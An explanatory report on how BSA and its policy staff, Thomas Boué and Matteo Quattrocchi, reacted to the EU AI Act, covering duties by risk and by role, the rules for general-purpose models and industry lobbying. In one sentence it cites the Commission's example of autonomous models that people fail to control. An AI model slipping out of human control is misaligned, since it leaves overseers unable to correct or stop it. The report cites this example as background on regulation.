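# Thomas Boué and BSA on the EU AI Act: reactions to the December 2023 deal and the 2024 adoption

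## Who are Thomas Boué and BSA, and what were they reacting to?

Thomas Boué is director general of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at BSA, the trade association of the business software industry. Part of his job is to present the industry's views to lawmakers in Brussels. From 2021, those lawmakers were working on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Negotiators agreed the Act's main points on the night of 8 December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

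BSA commented publicly at several steps between those two dates, but the speaker was Matteo Quattrocchi, its director of policy for the same region. The quotations on the Act attributed to Boué come from April 2021 and autumn 2024. Anyone who cites "Boué's reaction to the AI Act deal" is therefore probably citing Quattrocchi, or BSA as an organisation.

### BSA and its members

The association was called BSA | The Software Alliance in 2023 and 2024 and now calls itself the Business Software Alliance. In its press releases from that time, including *AI Act Helps Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), BSA said it had its headquarters in Washington and operations in more than 30 countries.

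Three months before the EU deal, BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, gave a US Senate subcommittee a full list of BSA's members. *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (Espinel, 2023) lists 39 companies, including Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, Siemens Industry Software, Workday and Zoom. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI were not among them. The members all sell software to other organisations. Espinel's examples included DocuSign's tools for analysing contracts, Zendesk's software for sorting customer requests and a Databricks platform that the pharmacy chain Walgreens uses to forecast demand for medicines.

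BSA's membership shifted towards makers of large AI models while the Act was going through its last stages. BSA announced the work-management company Asana as a member in November 2023, and the AI start-up Cohere followed in spring 2024. On 3 July 2024, BSA (2024) announced that OpenAI had joined. In *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member*, a report for the news outlet Semafor, Chon (2024) called BSA a lobbying group and described the move as part of OpenAI's effort to gain influence in Washington. OpenAI joined six weeks after the Act's final adoption, so BSA did not yet represent it when Quattrocchi commented on the deal and the votes.

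BSA supported some AI legislation. Espinel urged the US Congress to pass a law without delay that would require companies to run risk management programmes, carry out yearly impact assessments of high-risk uses and certify publicly that they had done both. An impact assessment is a document in which a company identifies the harm a system might do, estimates how serious it could be and records the steps taken against it. Espinel used "high-risk" to mean systems that decide whether a person is eligible for things like housing, a job, credit, education or insurance. Several of these uses are also on the EU's list.

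### Boué's post

According to BSA's staff profile *Thomas Boué* (2024), Boué joined its Brussels office in May 2009 after almost five years at a public affairs consultancy in the city. Another BSA biography identifies the consultancy as Weber Shandwick, where he advised clients on technology policy and represented them before the EU institutions. Earlier, he worked at the EU office of the Paris Chamber of Commerce and Industry, where he lobbied the institutions on trade, education and labour.

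Boué's job covers far more than AI. According to BSA's staff page, *Thomas Boué*, he oversees all of the association's public policy work in the region, advises members on legal developments and leads on security and privacy. The excerpted list of his subjects there runs from intellectual property to cloud computing and does not include AI, though a speaker biography from CPDP, a conference on computers, privacy and data protection, does mention it. The biography also lists him as a member of the UK's International Data Transfers Expert Council.

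Boué thus oversaw the regional policy work that included Quattrocchi's statements, and the two probably had no serious disagreement about the Act. But that is an inference from their job titles, so Quattrocchi's statements can't be attributed to Boué.

### What the AI Act does

The Act takes what lawmakers and BSA both call a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), the EU executive's announcement on the day the law took effect, describes four levels of risk.

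The Act bans the uses at the top. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a current overview of the law, lists nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The law the EU adopted in 2024 had only eight. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, added the ninth, which covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

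The tier below the bans covers high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell and use if the systems meet strict requirements. Examples include software that sorts CVs or scores exams, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, AI-based medical software, and safety components in transport networks or surgical robots. The requirements cover risk mitigation, data quality, information for users and human oversight. Sidley's *One Step Closer* (2024), a law firm's note on the final vote, also lists technical documentation, record-keeping and conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements.

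The third level imposes transparency duties. A chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and certain AI-generated content needs a label. Everything else carries no obligation under the Act. The Commission says this covers most AI, and gives spam filters and video games as examples.

BSA's members have products at more than one of these levels. A customer-service chatbot falls under the transparency duties. Contract analysis like DocuSign's would normally carry no obligation, while a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The same supplier can sell all three, and the level depends on both how the supplier built the software and how the customer uses it.

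General-purpose AI (GPAI) models can perform many tasks, and other companies can build them into many products, so their developers cannot know every use in advance. The Act therefore places duties on the providers of the models themselves, separate from its rules that classify AI by use. It also provides for a voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply on matters such as transparency, copyright and risk management. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises this part of the law. In August 2024 the code did not yet exist, and the Commission was still consulting on it.

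These parts of the Act take effect at different times. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act Adopted* (2024), another law firm's summary, gave the original timetable as about six months for the bans, one year for the GPAI rules, two years for most other obligations and three for some of them, particularly those on AI safety components in products that the EU already regulates. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the GPAI duties began on 2 August 2025 (BSA, 2025). The Digital Omnibus later postponed the high-risk duties, but in the spring of 2024 companies had to plan on the original dates.

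They also had to plan for the Act wherever they were based. Sidley pointed out that it binds a provider outside the EU that places an AI system on the EU market, and can bind other providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU are meant to use the system's output. The Act was therefore relevant to BSA, which is based in Washington and has many American members.

### Why software sellers care who bears which duty

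The Act gives companies different duties depending on their role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses an AI system in its work. BSA's own papers usually say "developer" where the Act says "provider", though the terms are not identical. Importers, distributors and product manufacturers also have obligations, but most BSA members are providers and their customers are deployers.

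BSA's *AI Developers and Deployers*, a two-page paper from March 2023, uses the example of a bank to explain the association's interest. A software company designs a system that helps the bank sort loan applications. The software company knows what data it used to train the system and how the features work. Only the bank meets the applicants and chooses who gets a loan, so it is better able to judge whether its lending is fair and to add safeguards. A law that held the software company responsible for the fairness of each loan, or the bank responsible for the training data, would make one business answer for something only the other can see.

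BSA's remedy was to split the documentation for high-risk systems between developers and deployers. The developer would document the system's intended purpose, its known limitations and risks, the training data and how the system was tested before sale. The deployer would document its own purpose for using the system, the notices it gives to the people affected and how it monitors the system in use. The paper compares this with privacy law, which already distinguishes the controller, the company that decides how and why to process personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions.

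This argument suits an association of sellers, since it gives the customer every duty attached to actual use. It is also largely correct about who knows what in the bank example. Its weak point is that a bank can only judge a system it did not build if the seller tells it enough, and the paper lists what each side should document without specifying what the seller must pass on.

Two roles are often too few, so a later BSA paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, adds a third, the "integrator". One company develops a model, the integrator builds it into an application, perhaps after training it further, and another company uses the application in its business. Together, these companies form the AI value chain. The paper likens the model to an engine and the AI system to the car around it, with the steering wheel, seats and controls.

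Many business software companies are in that middle position. The paper's examples of integration are meeting summaries on a video platform and contract analysis in document software, which are close to what Zoom and DocuSign sell. Such a company relies on the model's developer to know how the model was trained, and on its customer to know how the product is used. Under the Act it will normally count as the provider of the finished system, even though another firm made the model inside it. This explains why BSA, which had few well-known model makers among its members in 2023, took such an interest in how the GPAI rules would fit with the rest of the Act.

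### From proposal to law, and who spoke for BSA

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. BSA (2021) responded the same day with a statement from Boué, who welcomed the focus on high-risk uses. The proposal then needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The two settled their differences in a trilogue, a negotiation over the text held with the Commission's help.

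The trilogue produced the political agreement of 8 December 2023, which settled the main points but not the final wording. BSA (2023) dated Quattrocchi's reaction Friday 8 December, although BSA says it issued the statement on Saturday. Quattrocchi congratulated the institutions and stressed how much technical work remained. At least one other BSA official, Aaron Cooper, then vice president for global policy, discussed the deal in the news, according to an entry in *Sitemap*, BSA's index of its website.

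On 2 February 2024 the member states' deputy ambassadors to the EU approved the negotiated text, and Parliament voted for it on 13 March. Quattrocchi made BSA's statement both times, the second in *Closer and Stronger* (2024). The Council gave final approval on 21 May, and after signature and publication the law entered into force on 1 August.

| Date | Event | Who spoke for BSA |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Thomas Boué |
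| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | Matteo Quattrocchi (statement issued on 9 December) |
| 2 February 2024 | Deputy ambassadors approve the text | Matteo Quattrocchi |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the Act | Matteo Quattrocchi |
| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts the Act | No statement found |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | No statement found |
| 27 November 2024 | No formal step; date of BSA's page | Thomas Boué, in an Economist Impact article |

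The table has two gaps because searches turned up no BSA statement on the Council's adoption or on the entry into force, and no press release title in the association's index is about either. BSA may still have commented elsewhere, such as to a journalist or on social media. On 21 May, the day of the Council's adoption, BSA (2024) published a statement on a pledge AI companies made at the Seoul summit, but it names no speaker and does not mention the AI Act.

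One document falls between the two dates, but it is a poor guide to BSA's reaction. Bundestag's *EU AI Act* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, contains a short description of BSA's position, dated 29 June 2024, in which BSA recommends that EU lawmakers keep the risk-based approach in the final version of the Act. The Council had adopted the final version more than five weeks earlier, so the wording probably dates from the negotiations.

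Boué's name appears in the index again in the summer of 2024, in the title of a news item about impact assessments in "the latest EU digital rules". It is unclear from the title which rules these are. The clearest later quotation is in the last row of the table. It directly concerns the AI Act, and BSA (2024) reposted it from Economist Impact. By then the law had been in force for almost four months.

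## What did BSA and Boué welcome in the AI Act?

BSA and Boué mainly welcomed the way the AI Act reserves its strict duties for risky uses of AI. Boué praised this in April 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. Quattrocchi praised it again for BSA in February 2024, and also welcomed that the Act gives companies different duties according to their role and defines AI much as other countries do. In November 2024 Boué said the Act deals with risks along the value chain "rather than regulating the underlying models", which fairly describes the high-risk rules but not the whole Act.

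### From the proposal to the deal

In BSA's statement on the day of the Commission's proposal, Boué said the association was pleased that the Commission had focused on high-risk uses. He considered the proposal's safeguards for those uses still more important, because they would let people benefit from AI even where the risks were significant. He called this "a sound approach and one that BSA has consistently advocated for". A sellers' association has reason to like it, because it lets companies sell high-risk software that meets strict requirements instead of banning it.

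Boué also urged EU lawmakers to work with international partners on the proposal, which was the first of its kind in the world, "to avoid drafting legislation in isolation". He wanted a broad range of interested parties to take part in both drafting and implementation, so that the rules could keep up with the technology. He did not criticise any particular provision.

BSA returned to both themes in the summer of 2023, before the last round of negotiations. In a summary dated 31 July, BSA (2023) said it had firmly backed the way the "original" proposal tied duties to risk, and asked lawmakers to keep this in the final version. The word "original" suggests that BSA was worried about changes made since 2021, although BSA did not name any there. In September, Clasen and Tar (2023) reported in Euractiv that BSA wanted a definition of AI "in line with other global partners" and a definition of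 high-risk AI and its use.

Quattrocchi's statement on the December deal contained little specific praise, which made sense because the final text did not exist yet. According to BSA, he said a balanced framework that "promotes responsible technology and protects citizens' rights" was of the utmost importance. He mentioned the risk-based approach only as something BSA wanted to help put into practice. *BSA Director, Policy Matteo Quattrocchi Discusses Passage of EU AI Act* (Volpicelli, 2023), a Politico Pro report that BSA listed on its website, quoted him three days after the deal. BSA's introduction to the report says he praised the Act for its risk-based approach, but the sentence quoted there is the one about a balanced framework, which does not mention risk.

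By 2 February 2024 a text was available, and Quattrocchi was more specific in a statement published by BSA. He said the Act reflected "several priorities that BSA has advocated globally", including the risk-based approach and duties "tailored to a company's role". He called it particularly important that the definition of AI was in line with the work of international partners.

### Duties set by risk

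The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A software company starts from what its product is for to find out whether it is high-risk, and does not normally have to calculate the risk.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check under other EU laws, or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Most high-risk business software will probably qualify through Annex III. A provider can still classify a system on that list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work for an assessment.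 If the authorities disagree, they can require corrective measures.

This can put similar recruitment tools in different categories. In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Tools that put information from CVs into a searchable database or schedule interviews are exempt. A tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs falls outside the high-risk category because the employer does not control it. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises that common workplace AI tools, such as those that draft job adverts and annual reviews, are generally not high-risk, but warns that the classification is not always clear.

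BSA got much of what it had asked for here. The final Act kept the original approach, and the Act's list of uses roughly defines high-risk AI. BSA can't take much credit for the approach, which was already in the Commission's first proposal.

### Duties set by role

BSA's July 2023 summary and the Euractiv report do not mention duties by role. BSA's request for them goes back at least to its March 2023 paper, which proposed dividing the documentation between the developer of a system and the business that uses it.

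The Act makes a similar division but gives the provider the larger share. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, describe a chain with three layers: providers of GPAI models, providers of AI systems, and deployers or other operators. They call system providers the "primary accountable actors" of the original framework. Many BSA members are system providers, so the arrangement Quattrocchi praised gives them a good deal of work. They benefit because their customers also have duties and do not pass every problem back to the seller.

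A customer that changes a product enough can become its provider.

### A definition in line with other countries

Quattrocchi did not say which international partners he meant, but he was probably referring to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include most EU countries, the United States and Japan. According to the OECD (2024), its members approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023, a month before the EU deal.

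The OECD's *What is AI?* and Article 3 use very similar wording. Both describe a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce something, such as a prediction or a decision, that can affect the physical or virtual world. The OECD adds in a separate sentence that systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after release, and the EU moved both points into the definition itself. The similarity was deliberate, as the European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations.

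With a shared definition, a company that sells the same software in Europe, Japan and the United States doesn't have to work out separately for each market whether it is selling AI. But laws with similar definitions may still cover different systems. The OECD describes its definition as inclusive, covering both simple and complex systems, and accepts that policymakers may need to narrow it for a particular purpose.

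The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) narrow the Act's definition of AI somewhat. A system must have some autonomy, but it has enough if it can generate an output by itself from what a person types in. It does not need to be able to learn after release. The guidelines exclude software that only follows rules written by people, and some systems that merely speed up well-established mathematical methods. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

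### Boué's remark about models

*EMEA Policy Director General Thomas Boué Discusses the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Economist, 2024), BSA's repost of Boué's comments from Economist Impact, opens with the sentence "This is the right approach". The sentence is outside the quotation marks, so it may paraphrase Boué but can't be treated as a direct quote.

Boué said that "rather than regulating the underlying models", the approach "acknowledges that risks emerge across the AI value chain". He gave the example of a company that licenses an AI model and refines it with its own data, "which can introduce bias", and said, "This is what the act is targeting."

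He did not say what the company uses the model for. An employer, for example, might license a GPAI model, train it further on the CVs of its past hires and use the result to rank new applicants. If most of those hires were men, the refined model may learn to rank men higher, even if the original did not. The supplier has never seen those CVs, so the employer is the one that can find the problem.

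The Act treats the employer as a provider here, even if it never sells the tool. Under Article 3, a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, and putting into service includes the company's own use. Schnurr reaches the same result for a company that instead licenses a finished general-purpose chat system and builds a CV filter on top of it. Under Article 25, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even if it did no further training.

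The employer uses the tool too, so it is also a deployer. The model supplier's main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The system provider's come from Article 16, as reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and from the technical requirements that Schnurr lists. The deployer's are in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
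| Model supplier | Provider of a GPAI model | Document the model for the authorities, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Employer, before first use | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manage risks, control data quality, document the system, complete a conformity assessment, attach the CE marking that signals compliance, register the system |
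| Employer, during use | Deployer of the same system | Assign competent people to oversee it, use relevant and representative input data, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, inform applicants |

The biased CVs mainly fall under the second row. The employer must deal with them in its data and risk checks before it ranks anyone.

If the employer buys a finished recruitment tool instead, the vendor is normally the provider and the employer only a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the employer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the tool, though a contract can allocate the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the vendor's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

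Refining a bought tool with new data may or may not be a substantial modification, which would make the customer a provider. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then feeds it attendance records and performance reviews to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds analysis of video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is one, even though it could change the results for different groups. A vendor that plans for such retraining in its first assessment can keep its customers from becoming providers by accident.

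Ordinary office use is even harder to classify. Schnurr considers a company that gives all its employees a general AI assistant, which HR staff then use to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If that use made the assistant a high-risk system, a great many employers would become providers without having built anything. Schnurr thinks this could undermine the risk-based approach. The difficulty is real, although the paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and had support or input from companies including Microsoft, a BSA member.

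When an employer takes over as provider, the amended Article 25 requires the company that first supplied the system to give the employer sufficient technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, where relevant. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a term could have all the duties of a provider but much less of the information it needs to meet them. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement on information, access and assistance for an AI model or other component inside a high-risk system.

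### When refining a model makes a new model provider

So far the employer is the provider of a system. It could also become the provider of a GPAI model, but only by retraining one on an enormous scale. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new model provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

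For a model trained with 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^24. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose AI model.

An employer training a model on CVs would fall far short of this threshold. The guidelines note that training compute is typically proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so for a given model, a third of the compute means roughly a third of the data. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each would come to one billion tokens, or 0.01% of the original data. The employer would need more than 3,000 times as many CVs to reach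 a third.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold. A company that crossed it would generally have to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company would also take on the additional duties for such models.

### Does the Act leave the models alone?

In Boué's hiring example, the high-risk rules work as he said the Act does. The company that introduces the bias becomes responsible for it because of what it built and what it uses the system for.

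His contrast with "regulating the underlying models" is mistaken, because Articles 51 to 56 do regulate them. The duties in Article 53 apply to GPAI model providers whether or not any customer uses the model for something high-risk, with some exemptions for open-source models. The provider of a model that may pose systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. These rules depend on the model's capabilities and the computing power behind it, not on whether it is used for purposes such as hiring.

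Boué's description fits the 2021 proposal better. Meyers and colleagues explain that lawmakers first built the Act around AI systems and the context of their use, then added a parallel regime for models after large ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, appeared during the negotiations. Boué probably knew about the second regime, since BSA objected to some of the GPAI rules. He may have been talking only about the high-risk part of the Act, but BSA's page starts partway through the article and doesn't show what "this" referred to.

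The model rules also help companies along the value chain that Boué described. Article 53 requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' limits and meet their own obligations. The employer in the hiring example would depend on that information to tell whether a bias came from its own CVs or was already in the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for AI models with fines since 2 August 2026, but the deployer duties for hiring tools don't start until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

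## What did BSA find unclear or burdensome?

BSA's main objection was that the AI Act puts duties on general-purpose AI models regardless of their use. BSA and other industry groups campaigned unsuccessfully against this before the December 2023 deal. In February 2024 Quattrocchi raised the point again in gentler terms. He also noted that compliance and supervision would be complex and that the deadlines were tight.

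BSA had already raised this objection in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, when it led a joint statement in which ten associations urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act (BSA, 2022). By the autumn of 2023, both the Council and Parliament had written rules for general-purpose AI into their versions, so BSA and its allies tried to narrow those rules.

### The letter of September 2023

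BSA was one of 15 associations that signed *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), a letter dated 29 September. Others included CCIA Europe, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and DOT Europe, another technology association. The signatories complained of overlapping rules, "vague concepts" and longer lists of banned and high-risk uses.

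They made eight demands. One, for workable rules with little red tape, is too general to check against the final Act. The other seven had mixed results.

| Demand | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications | Puts duties on model providers whatever the use | Lost |
| Let developers forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what others do | Frees a system provider that rules out high-risk use from helping a customer that ignores this; model providers keep their duties | Partly met |
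| Balance responsibilities and share information along the value chain | Makes model providers inform companies that build on their models | Largely met |
| Limit the high-risk list to truly high-risk uses | Keeps broad categories, but lets a provider show that its system poses no significant risk | Partly met |
| Do not duplicate existing law | Applies alongside data protection, copyright and product safety law | Mostly lost |
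| Do not ban legitimate practices such as biometric categorisation | Bans categorisation that infers sensitive traits such as religion; its definition leaves out some technically necessary uses within another service | Partly met |
| Support open-source AI | Exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk | Largely met |

Others strongly opposed the second demand. Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* argued that developers of general-purpose systems should not be able to avoid responsibility with a "boilerplate legal disclaimer". The final Act allows something close to such a disclaimer for systems, but a model provider can't use one to escape its basic duties.

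In its own paper, published nine days before the letter, BSA asked for a "precise and feasible" definition of high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Business Software Alliance calls on co-legislators to clarify certain definitions* (2023).

### The statement of November 2023

On 27 November, eleven days before the deal, BSA (2023) published a second joint text with only five other associations, including CCIA and DOT Europe, which had also signed the first. Negotiators were then stuck on what to do about foundation models, the large models that can serve as a base for many products. According to the German AI Association (2023), Germany, France and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for the developers of these models, while Parliament wanted duties for all of them.

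The six associations made three main objections. The next day, the Council's presidency sent member states a compromise text, published in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Readers can use it to see how each point changed before the final Act.

**Unclear definitions.** In the joint statement, the associations complained of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". The definitions did diverge, because the Council had written rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) *systems* and Parliament for foundation *models*. The final Act gave BSA common definitions of a GPAI model and of a GPAI system based on one, but they aren't very precise. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks competently, which leaves a lot of room for argument. The preamble adds that a model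 with at least a billion parameters (the values it learns in training) should count if its developer trained it in a certain way on a large amount of data. Even after the Act was in force, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* promised further clarification of what counts as a GPAI model.

The associations objected to singling out models as "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria "not clearly linked to the level of risk". They wanted any technical measure to rest on scientific consensus and consultation with experts. Despite the objection, the final text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still uses "high-impact capabilities" as a test for systemic risk, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. The presidency's draft had set the threshold at 10^26, so the final version covers models trained with less compute.

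Other changes favoured the industry. Under the draft, a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU would have been presumed to have a significant impact on the market, and so placed in the systemic-risk group. That is not many customers for a large business software company. In the final Act, the same figure is one of seven criteria that the Commission must consider when it designates a model itself, according to Annex XIII on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The draft would also have required every GPAI provider to carry out standardised model evaluations, but the final Act requires them only for models with systemic risk. The associations may have influenced these changes, but so may the three governments that wanted lighter rules.

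**Copyright.** The associations saw no need for new requirements on copyrighted training data, because EU copyright law already allowed text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, and let rightsholders opt out. They called further rules "out of place" in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and said nobody had assessed the effects of such a late addition. The Act nevertheless requires GPAI providers, even those with open-source models, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The summary is the more substantial addition, since the policy mostly makes providers show how they respect the existing opt-out.

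The associations made one positive request, for a formal way for model providers to share information with the companies that deploy their models. They got it, but it is hard to reconcile with their main objection, because a model provider often can't know which customers will build something high-risk. If the provider had to inform customers only once they began building such a product, they might already have designed it without the information.

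### Why lawmakers put duties on the models

According to the presidency's note, the Council and Parliament, too, wanted to distribute responsibilities more fairly along the value chain, and both had added their rules for that reason. The presidency described its focus on GPAI models as technology-neutral, whereas the associations said the proposals lacked technology neutrality.

The stricter duties have a different justification. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and autonomous models that people fail to control. Nobody sells a model intended for developing such weapons, so rules that cover only intended uses would probably miss this danger. This is a good argument for some regulation of the most capable models, but a weaker one for duties on ordinary models.

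Lawmakers knew that computing power was a rough measure. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold should change as technology does. Computing power is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, whereas some capabilities become apparent only once people use the model.

### Quattrocchi's three concerns

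Quattrocchi returned to the models in *Ambition Is the Word*, a BSA blog post of 14 February 2024 explaining the agreed text. One of his headings was "A Risk-Based Approach – for Almost All AI". He wrote that the Act was meant to be risk-based but had come to include rules for GPAI models "regardless of the risk they may pose". This describes the law better than Boué's later remark that it did not regulate the underlying models. It fits the basic duties, which apply to nearly all GPAI models, but the stricter ones apply only to models with systemic risk, as Quattrocchi went on to explain.

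His second concern was the "complex compliance obligations" under an "equally intricate governance framework". The AI Office would supervise GPAI models, while national authorities would monitor high-risk systems and coordinate other authorities responsible for sectors such as employment. For a recruitment tool built on a GPAI model, the AI Office would deal with the model's provider, and a national authority would deal with the tool's provider. A data protection authority could also investigate how an employer using the tool handles applicants' data.

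Ebers (2024), a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, shares this worry in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He notes that member states can give enforcement to an existing body, such as a data protection authority, or create a new one, as Spain did. He fears duplicate procedures and, at worst, two fines for the same conduct. CCIA Europe, which signed both joint texts with BSA, supported the paper, though Ebers describes the research as independent.

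The duties also overlap. EU data protection law already requires human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The conditions and legal consequences differ, so the maker of the recruitment tool and its customers will have to work out how to satisfy both. This supports BSA's complaint about complexity, although some division of responsibilities was unavoidable once the EU decided to regulate both models and their uses.

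The third concern was the time allowed for compliance. Quattrocchi said the bans would apply six months after entry into force, the GPAI rules after 12 months and the high-risk rules after 24. The 24-month deadline was the relevant one for most business software.

But companies would spend part of this time without the documents they needed. The AI Office had nine months to draw up the code of practice for GPAI, so even if it finished on time, providers would have only three months to study the code before their duties began. Companies with high-risk systems were waiting for standards that Quattrocchi called "yet-to-be-developed".

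Boué had been more direct in BSA's statement of 2 February, where he spoke of "outstanding questions and concerns", particularly about the "ambitious timeline" for both compliance and the drafting of guidelines. This shows that "ambitious", which he used repeatedly in the blog post, was not simply a compliment. His concern about the timeline was probably the best founded of the three, and the EU later postponed the high-risk duties.

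### Milder than its allies

BSA's partners from November were much blunter about the deal. CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) appeared on 9 December, the same day as BSA's congratulations. CCIA Europe's head, Daniel Friedlaender, said that negotiators had apparently put speed before quality, and warned of "potentially disastrous consequences" for Europe's economy. CCIA Europe did welcome the chance for developers to show that a system is not high-risk. DOT Europe (2023) said it was "disappointed by the significant departure from the original risk-based nature of the framework".

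DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost* (2023) shows that the complaint was not limited to signatories of the joint texts. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said that the attempt to regulate foundation models had turned the risk-based approach "on its head". The association also cited an estimate that compliance would cost a company of 50 people about €300,000. That estimate came from a study for the Commission's original impact assessment, so it can't measure the cost of the later GPAI rules.

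BSA had made much the same argument about models less than two weeks before the deal. Quattrocchi neither repeated nor withdrew that argument in his reaction to the deal, which BSA published.

The groups sounded more alike by February, but it was CCIA Europe (2024) that said many of the rules "remain unclear" and could slow down new AI applications. It also said that proper implementation would be crucial. Mangin's report for the news agency Agence Europe, *AI Act, several sectoral organisations stress importance of ensuring proper implementation*, quoted this next to Quattrocchi's call for more work on guidelines and standards.

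BSA did not explain why it was milder, but its membership may be part of the reason. CCIA's members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, as Meyer (2023) noted in the Fortune article *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*. Many of BSA's members built products on other companies' models, so they stood to gain from some of the duties on model providers. But Microsoft and IBM were also BSA members, and BSA may have thought that congratulations would get it a better hearing on the guidelines.

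### Critics who wanted a stricter law

Rights groups had nearly the opposite complaint. *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, by the digital rights group Access Now, attacked the rule that lets a provider show that its system is not high-risk after all. The group said that industry and governments had lobbied for this "filter", and that it let developers exempt themselves from their obligations. In *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, Aszódi (2023) had published a call by 118 organisations to remove the filter, three weeks before BSA and its allies asked for a narrower high-risk list.

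Ebers criticises the same part of the Act for the opposite reason. A tool that only detects duplicates in a dataset can fall into a high-risk category, and its provider then has to show and document that the tool qualifies for the exemption. He and the rights groups disagree about who should bear the consequences of a wrong classification. A wide exemption leaves more of them with people such as rejected job applicants, while a narrow one means more paperwork for makers of harmless software.

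Some groups also thought the GPAI duties were light. In the European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* (2023), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that most GPAI providers would mainly face transparency duties, and that only GPT-4 was then known to exceed the compute threshold. AlgorithmWatch had wanted accountability across the value chain. BSA used similar language, but AlgorithmWatch meant much more extensive obligations. The consumer organisation BEUC said in Meyer's report for Fortune that virtual assistants would be "basically unregulated".

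Many of the rights groups' objections had little to do with business software. Access Now was particularly concerned about exceptions for police, migration authorities and national security. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression organisation, was disappointed that the Act was not based more on human rights, but welcomed its technical requirements for developers and the ways it lets affected people seek redress.

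### Is the Act truly risk-based?

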